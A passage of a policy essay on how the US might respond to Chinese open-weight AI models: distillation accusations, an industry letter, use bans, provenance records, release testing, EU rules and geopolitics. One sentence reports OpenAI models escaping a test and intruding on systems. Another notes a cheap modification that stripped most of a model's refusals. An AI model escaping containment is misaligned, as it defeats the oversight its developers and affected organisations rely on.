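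On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. Moonshot AI had apparently not been added by early December. The government's main public step was the September advisory on distillation. It had also written a voluntary, seven-page framework, dated 31 July, for reviewing models before release. Bot Mutiny reports that the government refused to disclose the framework in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. American customers could still use Chinese models, and a DeepSeek model topped OpenRouter's rankings in the first week of December.

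### Who signed the industry letter

The industry's joint statement of 24 July started with 32 signatories and had 235 within a week. The copy posted by Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX, IBM and Palantir as signatories, but does not show when each joined. Anthropic is the most prominent company missing from the list. DoorDash signed, but Airbnb and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, are not on the list. Ai2 and Thinking Machines are also missing, although both publish weights.

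Most of the large signatories sell products or services that complement open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers, and Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI host open models. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, since it earns its money from closed models, but it has published gpt-oss and had little to lose by signing. The signatories never mention China. They argue that the government should not "prohibit open weights" and should avoid premature restrictions, so a company could sign and still accept a ban that covered only Chinese models.

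The other side's commercial interests are just as plain. Uren quotes an anonymous Axios source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source did not name the laboratories. Critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a denial. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could help Anthropic commercially if open models failed them more often than closed ones, but that would not make the proposal wrong, and Anthropic's own models would have to pass too.

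### The distillation charge

According to MeriTalk, the White House accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation in April, the week before the House inquiry began. In July Kratsios wrote that Moonshot AI had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distillation. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Kratsios named Anthropic's Fable as the model Moonshot copied, and that Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The September advisory extended the accusation to six companies.

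Little of the evidence is public. Bessent presumably meant patterns in a model's text that another model picks up when it trains on that text. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the patterns and the test. Even a clear match would show only that a Chinese model had learnt from the output of American models, not how its developer got that output, since the web contains a lot of text written by Claude and GPT. Account records would be stronger evidence, because they could show who collected the answers and whether they lied about their identity, but the American companies hold those records.

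Some of the transfer is ordinary trade. The House chairmen cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories, and IANS reports that the chairmen want more scrutiny of those sales.

Moonshot AI denies distilling Fable. Chinese experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) attribute the American threats to fear of losing a technological monopoly.

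Several Americans doubt that distillation explains K3's quality. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has no obvious reason to defend Moonshot AI, but he wrote that K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation". Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation. Fedasiuk points to original Chinese work, such as DeepSeek's change to reinforcement learning and Moonshot AI's methods for running many agents together.

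The agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens through distillation. That is very little compared with the 15 trillion on which even Apertus was trained, but it is plenty for the last stages of training. DeepSeek made its small R1 models by fine-tuning other models on about 800,000 examples, which would come to 4 billion tokens at 5,000 tokens each. Copied answers could therefore have taught K3 a good deal about reasoning and using tools, but most of its general knowledge must have come from elsewhere.

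Fedasiuk would punish the fraud without restricting distillation itself. Every laboratory distils models, including its own, and any customer can use a model's answers as training data, so a ban would be unenforceable. The signatories of the industry letter make a similar distinction between distillation and unlawful extraction from closed models.

### Free-riding on closed models

Distillation could weaken the case for treating open weights as public goods if it discourages the research that the copies depend on. Suppose a closed model has a commercial life of *T* months. Before training costs, it earns *π*₁ a month until an open model catches up after *L* months, and *π*₀ a month from then on. Its total earnings are

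*π*₁*L* + *π*₀(*T* − *L*).

With *T* = 12, *π*₁ = $400 million and *π*₀ = $100 million, a developer earns $3.0 billion if the lag is six months and $2.4 billion if it is four. A model that cost $2.7 billion to train would therefore pay for itself only with the six-month lag. If developers foresee a four-month lag, they won't train the model, and buyers will lose both it and the cheap open model that would have followed.

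Ball has argued that open weights discourage investment at the frontier, a view that Stout (2026) disputes in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. There is little sign of this effect so far. The large American companies increased their spending after R1, and the general capability lag hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. But the money that users of open models save is partly a transfer from closed developers, so not all of it is a gain to society.

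The argument is also a better case for acting against fraud than for restricting weights. A Chinese company that distilled Claude and sold the result as a closed service would take customers from Anthropic in the same way. A rival that caught up through its own research would shorten *L* just as much without wronging anyone.

### A ban on use

The House chairmen's 12 recommendations, as Bot Mutiny and IANS describe them, stop short of a general ban. They combine several of the options below, which differ in whom they bind and in what they do about existing copies:

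| Option | Who is bound | Means of enforcement | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | American users, hosts and download sites | Orders to platforms, penalties for users | Still work, but using them may become illegal |
| Purchasing limits | Agencies, contractors, perhaps infrastructure operators | Contract terms and audits | Stay legal for other work |
| Provenance records | Companies that sell products containing a model | Buyers' demands or a duty to disclose | Stay in use, with their origin known |
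| Tests before release | Developers | Refusal of permission to publish | Unaffected |
| Safe harbour | Laboratories that choose to join | Loss of antitrust protection | Unaffected |
| Public funding | Only those who take the money | Grant conditions | Unaffected |

The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, so a designation would not amount to a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes a designation as effectively blocking American access to a laboratory's technology, but Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, and Hugging Face could still run its GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Treasury sanctions would go further, since Americans generally may not do business with a sanctioned company. A large host could then no longer sign the agreement that Moonshot AI's licence requires. The effect on a small user who needs no agreement and pays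 nothing is less clear.

The supply-chain rules that Commerce drafted in 2025 would come closest to a real ban. In 2024 Commerce used the same kind of power to prohibit sales and updates of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, but people could lawfully keep using the copies they had. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a model's weights keep working, so a similar rule would deprive existing users only of new versions.

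Commentators disagree on whether officials could enforce a ban. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, considers it nearly impossible because anyone can download the weights. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, however, users have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which the government can reach. That is mostly right for K3, which needs data-centre equipment, but mostly wrong for GLM-5.3, which fits on a handful of gaming cards. Criminals can also download models from Chinese sites or rent machines abroad.

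The same article compares a ban to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns. But guns are rival goods. Somebody has to make and smuggle each illegal gun, whereas a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone who wants the model. A ban would probably end DoorDash's use of Kimi within months but hardly affect an attacker who was already breaking the law.

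Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a model on local servers, a model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, question whether a government could implement a ban at all and ask what it would mean for digital sovereignty. If a rule named only the original files, people could evade it by making a small change and renaming the result. Under a broader rule, investigators would have to trace which models a product was derived from, which its makers may not know.

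A ban would also deprive security teams of useful models. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate an intrusion by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. GLM-5.2 let the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Uren cites this case against an outright ban. An exemption for defenders would help, but only if they could get it before an emergency.

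### Purchasing limits and provenance records

The chairmen would keep Chinese models out of government systems and contractors' work for the government, with waivers in a few cases. They would also exclude these models from the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. The federal restrictions would be fairly easy to enforce, because the government can put conditions in its contracts and refuse to pay companies that break them. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had already moved in this direction by recommending that agencies contract only with developers whose language models are objective and free from top-down ideological bias.

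As news reports describe it, the chairmen's proposal would let a contractor use Qwen for private customers but not on government projects. Its reach would depend on what counts as contract work, because an engineer might use Cursor to write software for an agency in the morning and for a bank in the afternoon. Congress was stricter with Huawei in 2018, eventually barring agencies from hiring companies that used its equipment anywhere in their business.

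The infrastructure rule would bind private companies that sell nothing to the government, so it would need its own legal basis and inspectors. The rule is easier to justify for a model that controls a power company's equipment than for one that drafts its newsletters. The chairmen's limit to high-risk functions reflects this difference.

These rules would work only if buyers knew what they were buying. An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes as a formal record of a program's components and their supply-chain relationships. Under such a requirement, Anysphere would have had to list Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2 at launch. The chairmen also want a common standard for recording where models come from.

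Auditors can check such records if they have the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so comparing them with those of public models should reveal the base model. If a company offers its model only as a service, auditors have to rely on the model's behaviour, the company's traffic or an informant. Distillation is even harder to trace, because the new model may share no weights with the old one. A record does not make a model safer, but it is cheap to keep, works for models from any country, and would let Cursor's customers make the choice that Anysphere made for them.

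### Tests before release

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes treating Chinese models like any others and requiring safety tests for all models. This fits the evidence on danger better than a rule based on nationality. An attacker can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one with the same abilities, and a ban on Chinese models would needlessly block harmless ones.

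American law can require an American developer to wait for test results before releasing a model's weights, but it can't stop Moonshot AI from publishing in Beijing. It could forbid American sites and cloud companies to host an untested model. Officials can at least start testing early when a developer offers a new model as a service before releasing the weights, as Moonshot AI did with K3.

The tests would have to cover modified versions of the model that others could make. In one assessment, Z.ai's newest model refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests before the $4,400 modification that the House chairmen cite, and between 3 and 6 per cent after it. A regulator that tested only the original model would learn almost nothing about the danger of publishing the weights.

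The regulator would also need a threshold for approving releases. If it prohibited any release above a fixed level of cyber ability, American developers might be unable to publish a model that only equalled GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download. If it allowed anything no better than the strongest public model, each new Chinese release would raise the limit. A workable rule might let developers match what is already public but require strict tests for anything more capable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of American, European, Chinese and British approaches, likewise proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment, and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model.

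Requiring permission before publishing also raises a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. In American law on licensing speech, these protections usually include short deadlines and prompt court review. They would limit an agency's power to block a release by never deciding.

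### A safe harbour and public funding

Leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that a laboratory claiming this protection should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

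The schedule is the best part of the idea. Gupta and colleagues argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. Meta's record supports this, although it released Muse Spark Open a week before their paper appeared. A laboratory would accept the trade if the legal protection were worth more than the sales it lost to its own free model, and those losses would be small if the free model were a generation old.

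It would be hard to define "capable" strictly enough to stop a laboratory from meeting its obligation with a model nobody wanted. The trade also ties together two things that the government may want separately. If sharing the details of false accounts helps national security, officials should want every laboratory to do it, including one that refuses to publish weights. Anthropic, which publishes none of its models, might do without the protection.

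Public funding would place fewer demands on the laboratories but require more money from taxpayers. The House chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models. The industry signatories want computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and tests. The chairmen's report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, devotes about one page of recommendations to this national effort and about five to threat-sharing and defences. Computing at the laboratory Lambert proposed would cost $175 million a year, so the $5 billion that Congress provided for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment would pay for more than 28 years of it.

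Funding American open-weight models could give people who run Chinese models a reason to switch, though it can't remove those models from their computers. It is the only option that directly addresses what drew Airbnb and DoorDash to Chinese models, a good model at a low price. It won't stop criminals from using GLM-5.3, and a strong American model with published weights would give them one more model to choose from.

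### The NTIA report and the EU AI Act

Two earlier policies were meant as a middle course between banning open weights and ignoring them. One was set out in NTIA's 2024 report, which advised the US government not to restrict open weights on the evidence then available. The report recommended that officials collect evidence about risks, develop thresholds for evaluating it, and stay ready to act.

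Federal policy then moved further towards openness. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May the Trump administration began to rescind the rule, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts. The administration's July 2025 action plan encouraged open-weight models for their value to business, research and American influence abroad.

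The government has followed the monitoring half of NTIA's advice fairly well. CAISI has tested GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and published its findings on K3 before the weights came out. But the government has not announced what test result would lead to a restriction. Without an announced threshold, officials reacted in July to a model that CAISI found well behind the leading American models in cyber-attack, and they mostly talked about how its developer had trained it.

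The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on their models. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both duties, though it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyber-attacks.

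A common estimate of training computation is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights used for each token and *D* the number of training tokens. The large Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, comes to

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴,

which is below the line. K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the line after about 16 trillion tokens. It almost certainly had more than that. K3 would probably miss the exemption anyway, because the European Commission does not count a licence as free and open if some commercial users need separate permission.

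The computation used to train a model is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous the model is. A small model distilled from a dangerous one can stay below the limit, as can one trained by a more efficient method. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only if someone notices it.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a week after K3's weights came out. ComplexDiscovery warned companies at the time that the same model could carry different obligations in Europe and the United States. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot AI could remove K3 from its download page but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

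### Who gains when others build on a country's models

American officials and their critics both say they are defending American influence. In an August article in Just Security, Schiffer argues that a country gains when others build on its models, and that export controls may slow rivals but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Opponents of openness reply that publishing weights gives rivals the same capability.

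The gift to a rival depends on what it already has. If a published model has capability *c* and the best model available to the rival has capability *r*, the rival gains roughly

max(0, *c* − *r*).

Meta gave Chinese developers very little when it published Muse Spark Open, because the model was behind Kimi K3. China can likewise publish its best models without losing much strategic advantage while American laboratories are ahead. OpenAI, however, would give away its whole lead if it published its strongest model. The formula leaves out specific skills and design ideas that a rival might learn from a weaker model, but it suggests that the United States could compete for the world's developers by publishing models slightly behind its best. That policy is compatible with both sides' arguments. However, even a weaker model may give something new to criminals and small states, which start from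 a lower *r* than the Chinese government.

China gains less from publishing its models than the talk of dependence implies. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to Chinese developers, and what they spent on running the models went to whoever supplied the servers and chips. American companies that host DeepSeek and Qwen earn revenue from them, which helps explain why so many of these companies signed the letter. China would gain much more if its models worked best on Chinese chips or cloud services. For now, its clearest gains are in reputation and in influence over what researchers study.

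Closed models can give a government more direct power over foreign users. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even at allied institutions, and later reversed the order. No government could suspend access that way to a model on a user's own machine. The episode gave allies a practical reason to prefer open weights, including Chinese ones.

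That advantage lasts only as long as new versions keep coming. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If Beijing does close them, foreign users will keep their old copies. American developers could then win those users over without any ban, but only if they have comparable models to publish.
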